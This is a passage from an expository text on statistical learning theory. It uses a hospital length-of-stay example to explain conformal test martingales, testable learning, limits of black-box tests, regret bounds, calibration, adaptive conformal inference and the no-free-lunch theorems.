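where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. If p is uniform, this factor is 1 on average, so the game is fair. The sequence of capitals is a *conformal test martingale*.

With λ = 1, the factor is 2(1 − p). Suppose the hospital has a large archive and the next eight patients produce these p-values:

| Patient | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
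| 1 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 10.4 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 24.5 |

A gambler in a fair game has a probability of at most 1/c of ever multiplying the starting capital by c (*Ville's inequality*). If the hospital raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long it keeps watching. Here the alarm comes with the eighth patient. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) gives the example of a threshold of 100, which limits the chance to 1 per cent.

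Real shifts can take longer to detect. When emergencies rise from 20 to 50 per cent of admissions, as in the earlier example, the capital with λ = 0.6 typically grows by about 4 per cent per patient and takes around 80 patients to reach 20. If nothing changes, it typically shrinks by about 3 per cent per patient.

*Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that a martingale based on the full data can never gain anything, which is a reason to reduce each record to a p-value. For example, the fair odds that the next patient will stay longer than a week depend on whether 40 or 50 per cent of patients do so. Exchangeability allows both possibilities, so no bet on the outcome itself is fair in every case. The p-values have the same distribution in every case, so the gambler can bet on them, provided that the bets depend only on earlier p-values.

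The false-alarm bound holds for any fair betting strategy, but the power to detect a change depends on the strategy. A gambler who never bets never raises a false alarm but also never detects a change, and *Bayes, E-values and Testing* warns that a valid process can have no power. The gambler in the table would lose money if errors became smaller. The Simple Jumper, from *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), therefore combines betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting.

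Detecting patterns in the order of patients requires other betting strategies. Suppose long and short stays strictly alternate, and the hospital ranks patients by whether they stayed long. The p-values then alternate between the lower and upper halves of the range, and a gambler who makes the same bet every time will lose. A gambler who always bets everything on the opposite half from last time will double the capital with each patient and have 32 units after five. *Conformal testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2021) constructs martingales for data like these, in which each outcome depends on the previous one.

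Other changes can't be detected from the p-values. If errors grow for surgical patients and shrink for everyone else, the overall distribution of errors may stay the same, and then no bet on their ranks will gain. A change can also become harder to detect over time, because the new patients join the comparison group and their errors stop looking unusual.

### Algorithms that may refuse

For some assumptions, passing a test does guarantee something useful. The original examples are assumptions that make learning fast enough to be practical. One example involves *halfspaces*, which are rules of the form "long stay if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds t". The earlier bounds show that the halfspace with the fewest training errors is nearly the best one, but finding it can take too long. With d inputs, noisy outcomes and no assumption about the inputs, every known algorithm needs a number of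 steps exponential in d. If the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution (independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1), an algorithm can get within ε of the best halfspace's error rate in roughly d^(1/ε²) steps.

No finite sample can establish that a distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation, so the Gaussian assumption can't be tested directly. Even testing whether 100 yes-or-no inputs behave like independent fair coins takes on the order of 10¹⁵ records or more. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, therefore test only the properties that the learner needs. Their tester computes *low-degree moments*, which are averages of products of a few inputs at a time, and compares them with those of a Gaussian. If the moments match closely enough, low-degree polynomials approximate every halfspace well on this distribution,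 and the learner can find a good rule by fitting such a polynomial.

The tester and learner together must meet two conditions. If the inputs are Gaussian, the tester must be likely to accept. For any distribution, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner returns a rule whose risk exceeds that of the best halfspace by more than ε. Acceptance therefore supports the conclusion for which the hospital wanted the Gaussian assumption, that the learned rule is nearly as good as the best halfspace, but it does not show that the inputs are Gaussian. A held-out test could not replace the tester, because it measures the risk of the learned rule but not that of the best halfspace. The theorem still requires i.i.d. records, and even the best halfspace may predict poorly.

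For halfspaces, testing adds little to the running time of learning. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan needed about d^(1/ε⁴) steps to test and learn, and they report that a follow-up reduced this to about d^(1/ε²). But they also proved that testing can take far longer than learning. If the inputs are Gaussian, an algorithm can learn convex sets, which are regions without dents or holes, in roughly d^(√d) steps for a fixed ε. Any tester and learner together need a number of steps exponential in d.

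Researchers have since extended the idea to assumptions about errors in the outcomes. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) considers Massart noise, where each recorded outcome may be wrong with a probability that varies between cases but stays below a fixed limit under one half. It gives a polynomial-time tester and learner for Gaussian inputs and halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. It suggests trying this fast algorithm first and using a slower one with weaker assumptions only if the fast one rejects the data. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) covers halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the origin. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) extends the framework to learners that can request outcomes for cases of their choice. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) calls such algorithms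 "self-certifying" and applies the idea to a task other than learning, checking whether an unknown function is a halfspace.

### Refusing when new patients differ

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) applies the same approach to a change of population. The algorithm receives past records with outcomes and new records without them. It must be likely to accept if the two sets of inputs have the same distribution. If it accepts, its predictor must have a low error rate on the new patients, whatever the distribution of their inputs.

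Suppose, for example, that every past patient with a temperature above some threshold stayed long and every other patient left early. The highest temperature among those who left early was 38.0 degrees and the lowest among those who stayed long was 38.2, so the threshold lies between them. If the same threshold applies to the new patients, a rule that predicts a long stay above 38.1 degrees can be wrong only for those between 38.0 and 38.2. The algorithm counts the new patients in that range. If they make up 1 per cent of all new patients, it accepts and guarantees an error rate of about 1 per cent, and if they make up 20 per cent, it refuses.

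For other classes, the algorithm compares the moments of the old and new inputs and fits a polynomial to the past outcomes. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on past patients must also nearly agree on new ones.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, produced the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks that predict numbers, such as days in hospital. The table combines results from both papers, leaving out constants in the exponents:

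| Hypothesis class | Distribution of past inputs | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | log-concave, a family that includes the Gaussian | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, if one is perfect for both populations | Gaussian | d^(log(1/ε)) |
| Decision trees of size s | independent fair yes-or-no inputs | d^(log(s/ε)) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units | bounded, with limited influence of rare extremes | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
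| Convex sets | Gaussian | at least exponential in d |

For deeper networks, the running time of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' algorithm grows very quickly with the depth and the desired accuracy, so the efficient results do not extend to the large networks discussed earlier. Hospital records also rarely resemble the input distributions in the table.

If no predictor in the class is perfect for both populations, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of λ, the smallest combined risk from the earlier bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this term. If the meaning of the records is reversed, as in the earlier example, the algorithm will probably accept, but the guarantee will be too weak to be useful. The test detects changes in the inputs that matter to the class of predictors, but not changes in how inputs relate to outcomes.

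### Testing a predictor and testing a method

A held-out sample is enough to test one trained predictor, but testing the method that produced it is much harder. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) defines the risk of a method as the average risk of the predictors it would produce from many training sets of the same size. A hospital that trains one predictor and uses it for years needs to know that predictor's risk. The method's risk matters if the hospital retrains every month, or if a researcher wants to recommend the method to other hospitals.

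Suppose the hospital has 10,000 i.i.d. records and a method that trains on 1,000 of them. The method's risk is 5 per cent, and the hospital wants to certify that it is below 10 per cent, with at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying a method whose risk is 10 per cent or more. Certifying a single predictor trained on 1,000 records is easy, because the hospital can use the other 9,000 to estimate its risk to within about half a percentage point. But any *black-box* test that is valid without further assumptions has at most about a 9 per cent chance of certifying the method. A black-box test can run the method on any data but does not analyse how the method works.

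To see why, suppose a second method makes the same predictions as the first unless its training set contains a certain rare kind of record, in which case all its predictions are wrong. If one record in 18,500 is of this kind, about 5.3 per cent of training sets contain one, which raises the method's risk to 10 per cent. A valid test may certify this second method at most 5 per cent of the time. But 58 per cent of archives with 10,000 records contain no record of the rare kind, and the test then cannot distinguish the two methods. It can therefore certify the first method with probability at most 5/58, or about 9 per cent. The test could also try invented records, but with infinitely many possible records it would be unlikely to include the harmful kind.

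A very simple test almost reaches this limit. It divides the archive into nine batches, trains the method on 1,000 records from each, tests each predictor on one further record, and counts the errors. It certifies the good method about 8 per cent of the time, so cross-validation, resampling and simulated data can improve on it only slightly. High power is impossible here, by Luo and Barber's formula, unless the archive is dozens of times larger than the training set. If the loss has no upper bound, as when errors are measured in days, no black-box test can certify a good method more often than the 5 per cent allowed for a bad one, however large the archive is.

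Luo and Barber show that the same limit applies even if the method is assumed to be *stable*, meaning that removing one training record changes its loss on a new case only slightly on average. The exception is when the stability is so strong that all training sets of that size lead to predictors with nearly the same risk, so testing one predictor is enough to test the method.

The hospital also cannot easily verify stability by experiment. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) shows that a similar limit applies when data are scarce, and *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the analysis to tests with limited computing power. For some methods, including ridge regression and averages of predictors trained on resampled data, mathematicians have instead proved stability from the definition of the method.

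## Can a guarantee hold with no assumption about how the data arise?

The guarantees for new patients described so far all assume some link between those patients and earlier ones. Another family of theorems assumes no such link and treats prediction as a repeated game against an opponent who may choose the outcomes in any way, even to make the forecaster perform badly. A guarantee that holds against every opponent also holds for real patients, whether or not they are exchangeable.

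### Following the best of many experts

Suppose the hospital has 100 sources of forecasts, called *experts*, such as doctors, simple rules and trained predictors. For each patient, the hospital picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to the expert's current weight, and uses that expert's forecast. When the patient goes home, the hospital learns every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. The hospital's *regret* is its total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single expert.

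The *exponential weights* algorithm, also known as Hedge, gives each of the N experts a starting weight of 1. After each patient, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the expert's loss on that patient. If η is 0.06, an expert that gives a wrong yes-or-no answer loses about 6 per cent of its weight.

To bound the regret, we follow the sum of all the weights. Let pᵢ be the probability of picking expert i. One patient multiplies the sum by

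Σ pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ) ≤ e^(−η·Σ pᵢℓᵢ + η²/8).

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which also gave the bound for a single rule. There the randomness came from the patients. Here it comes from the hospital's own choice of expert, so the patients can be anything. After n patients, the sum is therefore at most N·e^(−ηL + nη²/8), where L is the hospital's total expected loss. It is also at least the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

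L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + nη/8.

With η = √(8 ln N/n), the right-hand side is √(n ln N/2). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this bound, which comes from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. For 10,000 patients and 100 experts, the bound is 152, or 1.5 points per patient. If the hospital does not know the number of patients in advance, it can reduce η over time. Chernov proves a bound of √(n ln N) for this case, or 215 here, in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010).

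The random choice is essential. Suppose one expert always predicts a long stay and another always predicts a short one. If the hospital chooses deterministically, an opponent who can work out its choices can make it wrong about all 10,000 patients, although one of the two experts is right about at least 5,000. If the hospital chooses at random using exponential weights, its expected number of errors exceeds the better expert's by at most 59.

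The bound compares the hospital's errors only with those of its experts. If the best expert is wrong about 45 per cent of patients, the hospital may be wrong about 46.5 per cent. If 40 per cent of patients stay longer than a week, the hospital would do better to predict that nobody will. Adding that constant forecast as a 101st expert raises the regret bound by less than one error, so the hospital can include many experts without weakening the guarantee much, but at least one of them must predict well for the guarantee to be useful. Meta-induction and Solomonoff induction, discussed in the next section, also rely on regret bounds.

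The best single expert can also be a weak standard when conditions change. Suppose one expert is right about the first 5,000 patients and wrong about the rest, another does the opposite, and no other expert does better overall. The bound then allows 5,152 errors, although switching from the first expert to the second after patient 5,000 would have avoided them all. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, make a similar objection to judging prediction intervals against a single threshold chosen with hindsight.

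### Calibration on any sequence

Calibration compares the forecasts with the outcomes, not with experts. For each forecast value, such as 30 per cent, the gap is the difference between the number of long stays among the patients who received that forecast and the number it implied. The calibration error is the sum of the sizes of these gaps, divided by the total number of patients.

Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster can keep this error small on every sequence. Suppose each patient stays beyond a week if the forecast is below 50 per cent, and leaves sooner otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 points too low or at least 50 points too high. Patients with the same forecast all have the same outcome, so their errors don't cancel, and the calibration error is at least 50 points however long the sequence is.

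Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on any sequence. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", and that the paper appeared in 1998, seven years after the technical report. Hart gives his own short proof, in which he imagines that the opponent reveals a method for choosing outcomes, which may itself be random. The forecaster then knows each patient's probability of a long stay and can announce it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error, and chance adds at most ½√(N/T) on average over T patients. With T = N³, the total is at most 1/N.

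This gives a good reply to each opponent whose method is known. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* states that, in a finite game where both players may randomise, if a player has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, then a single strategy does equally well against all of them. The forecaster therefore does not need to know the opponent's method. With ten forecast values (5, 15, … 95 per cent), 1,000 patients are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 10 percentage points, and 8,000 are enough for at most 5.

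At this rate, halving the error takes eight times as many patients. Nobody improved on the rate for over two decades. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first improvement with an explicit exponent, which lowers the factor to 7.8. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) reports a lower bound which implies that no method can achieve a rate with a factor below about 4.6.

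The theorem's one condition, stated by Dai and Fishelson, is that the opponent must choose each outcome without seeing the forecast just drawn. Performative forecasts, such as those that prompt staff to arrange home care early, violate this condition.

A weaker requirement, *smooth calibration*, treats nearly equal forecasts as the same, which removes both the condition and the need to randomise. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic algorithm whose forecasts lie within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated sequence over T forecasts. For 10,000 patients, that is at most 201, or an average of about 2 percentage points per forecast. The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, including those in which outcomes react to the forecasts. Ji and Gu prove that no forecaster can guarantee a total distance that grows more slowly than √T.

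A forecaster can be smoothly calibrated on the sequence of Oakes and Dawid by switching between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, because the long stays that follow 49.9 offset the short stays that follow 50.1. But anyone who prepares for a long stay whenever the forecast exceeds 50 per cent will be wrong about every patient. Perfect calibration rules this out, because no rule for adjusting perfectly calibrated forecasts can improve their expected score under a proper loss. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that smooth calibration alone does not give this protection, but that adding a little random noise to the forecasts before acting on them restores some of it. Noise of up to 5 percentage points either way would reduce the error rate here to about 50 per cent.

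### Betting against the forecasts

If long and short stays strictly alternate, forecasting a 50 per cent chance of a long stay for everyone is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because the next outcome is obvious. Vovk (2018) uses this standard example in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* to show that forecasts also need *resolution*, meaning they should be specific to what is known about each case.

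Vovk and Glenn Shafer's *game-theoretic probability* turns this into a stronger requirement by letting someone bet at the forecaster's prices. The forecaster announces a probability p of a long stay. A sceptic may then buy or sell, at price p, any number of tickets that pay 1 if the stay is long. Buying s tickets changes the sceptic's capital by s(y − p), where y is 1 for a long stay and 0 for a short one. The sceptic starts with capital 1 and must never risk going below zero. Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues (2018), in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability*, treat the capital as the strength of the evidence against the forecaster. Since later losses can wipe out this evidence, they also show how to insure it. For instance, a sceptic can bet in a way that always keeps at least half the square root of the highest capital another strategy has reached.

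When stays alternate, a sceptic can double the capital with every patient, like the gambler in the previous section, but can also profit from less regular patterns. Suppose half of the patients are emergencies, and 80 per cent of emergencies stay beyond a week, compared with 20 per cent of other patients. A forecast of 50 per cent for everyone is calibrated, and a sceptic who knows nothing about the patients cannot profit from it. A sceptic who sees the type of admission can stake 60 per cent of the capital each time, betting on a long stay for an emergency and a short one otherwise. The capital then typically grows by 21 per cent per patient and reaches 20 after about 16 patients.

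A forecaster can withstand such bets on every sequence if the sceptic must say in advance how many tickets, s(p), they would buy at each price p, and s(p) changes continuously with p. A negative s(p) means selling. If s(p) is positive at every price, the forecaster announces 100 per cent, and the tickets cannot pay more than they cost. If it is negative at every price, the forecaster announces zero. Otherwise s(p) is zero at some price, and the forecaster announces that price. The sceptic never gains. The argument does not cover the example of Oakes and Dawid, which corresponds to a sceptic who buys below 50 per cent and sells from 50 per cent up, so that s(p) jumps from positive to negative and is never zero.

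Vovk's algorithm applies this idea to a class of continuous tests at once, including tests that use the patients' records. For each test, the total mismatch between forecasts and outcomes grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of patients, and the constant is larger for sharper tests. For forecasts between 20 and 40 per cent, with the edges blurred over 10 percentage points, his bound on the mismatch is 258 long stays among 10,000 patients. If 2,000 of the forecasts fall in that range, they could still be 13 percentage points off on average.

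The value of such a guarantee depends on the tests. Suppose the only test compares the total number of long stays with the sum of the forecasts. A forecaster can pass it by giving the first patient a 50 per cent chance of a long stay, and each later patient 100 per cent if the previous patient had a long stay and 0 per cent if not. The two totals then differ by half a patient, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

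### Intervals that correct themselves

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, obtain coverage on any sequence with a simple change to split conformal prediction. Instead of always calibrating to the target miss rate α, the hospital calibrates patient t's interval to a working rate αₜ. It then updates this rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the stay and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 points, which widens later intervals, and each covered stay raises it by 0.1 points.

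The working rate cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the method gives an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the method gives an empty set, which always misses, so the rate falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T patients gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ · Σ (α − errₜ), with t = T on the left,

and dividing by γT shows that the miss rate differs from α by at most

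(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If the working rate starts at 0.1, this is 0.91/100, or 0.91 percentage points, after 10,000 patients. The hospital will have missed between 909 and 1,091 stays for any sequence of patients.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of stock prices, with a step size of 0.005. From 12 stocks, they selected four on which the ordinary method clearly failed. The ordinary method's coverage on these four strayed far from 90 per cent, for instance for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods varied no more than it would if each prediction had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing. The adaptive method also did well on the other eight stocks.

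The bound holds even when the intervals are useless. Suppose that after some day every stay falls outside any finite interval the hospital would give. The adaptive method misses 12 patients in a row, which takes its working rate below zero. It then repeats a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one miss, and the miss rate settles at 10 per cent.

A method can even follow this cycle without looking at the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes a "Trivial Predictor" that alternates between infinite and empty sets in fixed proportions. With nine infinite sets to each empty one, its miss rate is exactly 10 per cent after every ten patients, so it easily meets the bound of Gibbs and Candès.

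### What takes the place of the assumption

Vovk distinguishes theories by what they restrict. Statistical learning theory restricts how the data arise. Prediction with expert advice fixes a comparison class of forecasters, and game-theoretic forecasting fixes a set of tests. Adaptive conformal inference fixes only average coverage over time. A hospital that drops its assumptions about patients must still choose a comparison class, a set of tests or an average as its standard. If it chooses poorly, the guarantee will still hold but will be worthless.

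None of them guarantees coverage for the next patient. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that the usual conformal guarantee for a single new case is impossible on arbitrary sequences unless the method always includes every outcome. Whatever finite interval the hospital gives patient 10,001, an opponent can choose a length of stay outside it, and this miss changes the overall rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter stretches of time, but needs a smoothness assumption to turn these bounds into statements about the probability of coverage.

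### Is reliability always relative?

*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), draws on ideas like these to reject the usual division of uncertainty into an *aleatoric* part, which is irreducible, and an *epistemic* part, which more data would remove. The paper argues that this division is unfaithful to the practice of machine learning. It proposes checking instead whether a forecaster's prices avoid a Dutch book and whether a sceptic with limited information can exploit them. Under these tests, reliability is relative to a hypothesis class, a sceptic and the realised data, and not to a "metaphysical ground truth".

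In the essay *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Verma similarly argues that a forecaster cannot report how far its forecast is from the true distribution, because measuring that distance would require knowing the truth, and anyone who knew the truth would simply state it. Agreement among the predictors that fit the data cannot replace this measurement, since several networks trained to read handwritten digits may all confidently classify a picture of a shirt as a 3. Tests can refute forecasts but never verify them, and some patterns may be too hard for any efficient test to find, just as no efficient test can distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom generator from random output.

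Much of this account is right and agrees with the earlier sections. It also rightly requires more than coherence, since *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) shows that avoiding Dutch books across time puts no restriction on how forecasts at different times relate to each other.

The argument about distance does not fully support Verma's conclusion, however, because a hospital can bound its forecasts' distance from the true probabilities without knowing those probabilities. For forecasts of a long stay, the expected squared error equals the mean squared distance from the true probabilities plus the unavoidable variance of the outcomes. If the squared error on a large i.i.d. test sample averages 0.04, the root-mean-square distance is therefore at most about 20 percentage points. This bound relies on the sampling assumption, but it shows that the distance is meaningful and that data can limit it.

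A more serious difficulty is that the realised data lie in the past. Verma illustrates the advantage of an informed sceptic with seasons in which the "true probabilities" of rain are 80 and 20 per cent. The emergencies example above is based on this one. A relativist can reinterpret these probabilities as frequencies in the record. The record then shows only that the informed sceptic would have become rich, but a hospital choosing between two forecasters wants to know which will withstand sceptics next year. To answer that, it needs some reason to think that the frequencies will persist, which is again an assumption about the world.

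The choice of sceptic may also matter less in the long run than the word "relative" suggests. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) considers two forecasters who repeatedly issue probabilities for the whole infinite future. Either betting discredits at least one of them, or their forecasts converge in total variation. Forecasters who survive strong enough tests therefore end up agreeing, even though the theorem does not assume a true distribution. But the theorem does not bound how long agreement takes, so it is little help with 10,000 patients.

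### The case for keeping a true distribution

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) takes the statistician's traditional view, in which learning the true distribution would be the "non plus ultra of knowledge gain". The best argument for this standard is that it separates good methods from bad ones that satisfy the same worst-case guarantees. Liang and colleagues propose adding up, over all patients, how far the probability of coverage given the past is from 90 per cent. The trivial method is off by 0.1 for nine patients in ten and by 0.9 for the tenth, so its total over 10,000 patients is 1,800. For i.i.d. patients and continuous errors, a bound in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) limits the total for split conformal prediction to about 109.

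This standard can still be applied when the distribution changes. Liang and colleagues assume that cases are independent but allow their distribution to drift or jump. Their method checks for signs of change and discards outdated calibration data, and its total deviation is nearly the smallest that any method can guarantee. This deviation cannot be defined for a single arbitrary sequence, because without a distribution the probability of covering the next patient is undefined.

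If we assume a true distribution, we can also see when a worst-case guarantee is too strict. Over a million i.i.d. patients, perfect 90 per cent intervals would miss an average of 100,000 stays, with a standard deviation of 300. The adaptive method with a step size of 0.01 must finish within 91 misses of 100,000, so it has to suppress chance variation. It does this by widening some intervals and narrowing others, which makes its coverage fluctuate from patient to patient even when nothing about the patients has changed.

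Gui and colleagues calculate how tightly a method can limit its misses on every sequence and still match the rate of split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data. It can do both if the number of misses may stray from its target by an amount of order √T or more. Any tighter limit makes the total deviation grow faster. Their method uses the split conformal intervals and overrides them only when the limit requires it. With a limit of 0.9√T, for example, a hospital would be sure of missing between 910 and 1,090 of its first 10,000 patients, almost the same range as with the adaptive method. If the patients were i.i.d., it would seldom need to override an interval.

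## If every learner needs an inductive bias, can any learner be justified?

Every guarantee in the earlier sections leaves something for the hospital to choose, such as a hypothesis class, a prior, a score or a list of experts. These choices help determine the learner's *inductive bias*, its preference among predictors that fit the data equally well. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that every learner needs such a bias. Some readers have concluded that no learner is better justified than any other.

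### Predicting breakfast

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it tasted on previous days. There are eight possible histories. A prediction rule consists of one prediction for the first morning, two for the second (one for each possible first day) and four for the third, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

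The table shows how many errors two of these rules make. Both predict T on the first morning. After that, one predicts the same as yesterday and the other predicts the opposite.

| History | Errors of "same as yesterday" | Errors of "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

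Each of these two rules makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. The same is true of the other 126 rules. Whatever a rule predicts on a given morning, one outcome makes it right and the other makes it wrong, so each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history. If all histories have equal weight, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

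The argument also covers predictions from a patient's record. Suppose three yes-or-no questions divide patients into eight types, the type fully determines whether a stay is long, and the archive contains only six of the types. The two missing types then have four possible combinations of outcomes. Any predictor is right about both types under one combination, right about only one type under two combinations, and wrong about both under the remaining combination.

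### Wolpert's theorem and its average

Wolpert's theorem extends this to outcomes that are partly random. Let there be m possible inputs, and let S be an archive of n records, with n smaller than m. Write R_off for the risk on inputs that do not occur in the archive. For every learning algorithm A,

E[R_off(A(S))] = 1/2.

The expectation averages over archives and, uniformly, over all the ways outcomes could depend on inputs. Wolpert inferred that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this reading, cross-validation, which picks the method with the fewest errors on held-back data, is no better justified than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one with the most.

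This reading depends entirely on the uniform distribution, which treats the outcomes for different inputs like separate tosses of a fair coin. Suppose every feverish patient in the archive stayed beyond a week. Someone who believed in the uniform distribution would still give the next feverish patient a 50 per cent chance of a long stay, unless an identical record was already in the archive. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible, which explains why all learners do equally well there.

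Wolpert answered that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the real distribution over worlds favours it. He also averaged over non-uniform distributions, and found that as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only replaces a uniform weighting of worlds with a uniform weighting of distributions, which Wolpert also has to justify. They also doubt that probabilities of whole worlds make sense here. If these probabilities are degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that uniform beliefs are objectively correct, and if they are physical chances, someone must explain what process generates worlds.

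This reply seems right. In an earlier paper, Wolpert had claimed only that we cannot rule out a patternless universe by pure reasoning. That is true, but it doesn't show that algorithms are equally good.

### What survives without the average

A weaker result, which needs no distribution over worlds, is that any learner that takes only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a version from the textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. Suppose all inputs are equally common and the archive has at most half as many records as there are inputs, so at least half of the inputs are missing from it. Averaged over every possible assignment of outcomes to inputs, the learner gets half of the missing inputs wrong, so its average risk is at least 1/4. Its risk must therefore be at least 1/4 for at least one assignment. For that assignment,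 a "learner" that ignores the data and always returns the correct predictor has a risk of zero.

The proof also averages over all assignments, but only to show that a bad one exists, so it does not require them to be equally likely.

Gordon Belot proved that, for any computable rule for predicting infinite sequences of outcomes, another rule succeeds on all the same sequences and on others as well. Some rules are therefore strictly better than others, although none is best. The weaker result thus does not imply that all learners are equal.

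### Learners that take two inputs

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every function from data to predictors has a bias, but they deny that this undermines standard learning algorithms. Minimising training error requires a hypothesis class, and Bayes' rule requires a prior over a statistical model. These methods therefore take two inputs, the data and a class or model, and most of the bias comes from the second. A hospital and a bank can use the same method with different classes. A theorem showing that the method makes good use of whatever class or model it is given provides a *model-relative justification* for the method.

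This explains why minimising training error is better than maximising it. In the earlier example with a million rules and 10,000 i.i.d. records, the rule with the fewest training errors probably has a risk within 6 percentage points of the best in the class and, by the same argument, the rule with the most training errors is probably within 6 points of the worst. If the best rule is wrong for 10 per cent of patients and the worst for 90 per cent, minimising training error will probably give a risk of at most 16 per cent, and maximising it a risk of at least 84 per cent.

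The comparison holds even if we know nothing about the class. The minimiser's rule makes no more training errors than the maximiser's, so its risk can be at most 6 points higher than the maximiser's, whereas the maximiser's risk can be nearly 100 points higher than the minimiser's.

Wolpert's theorem also applies to these two methods, so they must perform equally well in his average. Suppose there are a billion equally common types of patient, and a coin toss decides the outcome for each type. In more than 99 per cent of the possible worlds, all million rules have a risk within 0.01 percentage points of 50 per cent, so it hardly matters which one a method picks. Minimising does much better in the rare worlds where some rules predict well, but it does slightly worse in others, and these differences cancel out in the average. A hospital that thinks its class may contain a good rule therefore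 has a clear reason to minimise.

A reviewer of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's paper objected that trusting low training error is itself a bias, since it assumes that the evidence is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, but trace this bias to the i.i.d. assumption. Without that assumption, the kinds of patients who had long stays in the hospital's records could start having short ones the day after the records were collected, and vice versa. The learner that maximises training error would then do better than the one that minimises it.

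Not every method separates neatly into an algorithm and a hypothesis class. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past patients, does not require a hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the separation is much more contentious for deep neural networks, where part of the bias seems to come from the training method.

### What justifies the choice of class?

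The hospital might justify using this class by saying that similar classes have predicted stays well in the past, and justify treating the records as i.i.d. by saying that recent years have resembled one another. Both reasons rely on inferring the future from the past, which is what the hospital was trying to justify.

David Hume described the difficulty in the eighteenth century. We cannot prove by logic that the future will resemble the past, because a future that differs from the past involves no contradiction. We cannot establish it from experience either, because arguing from experience requires assuming it.

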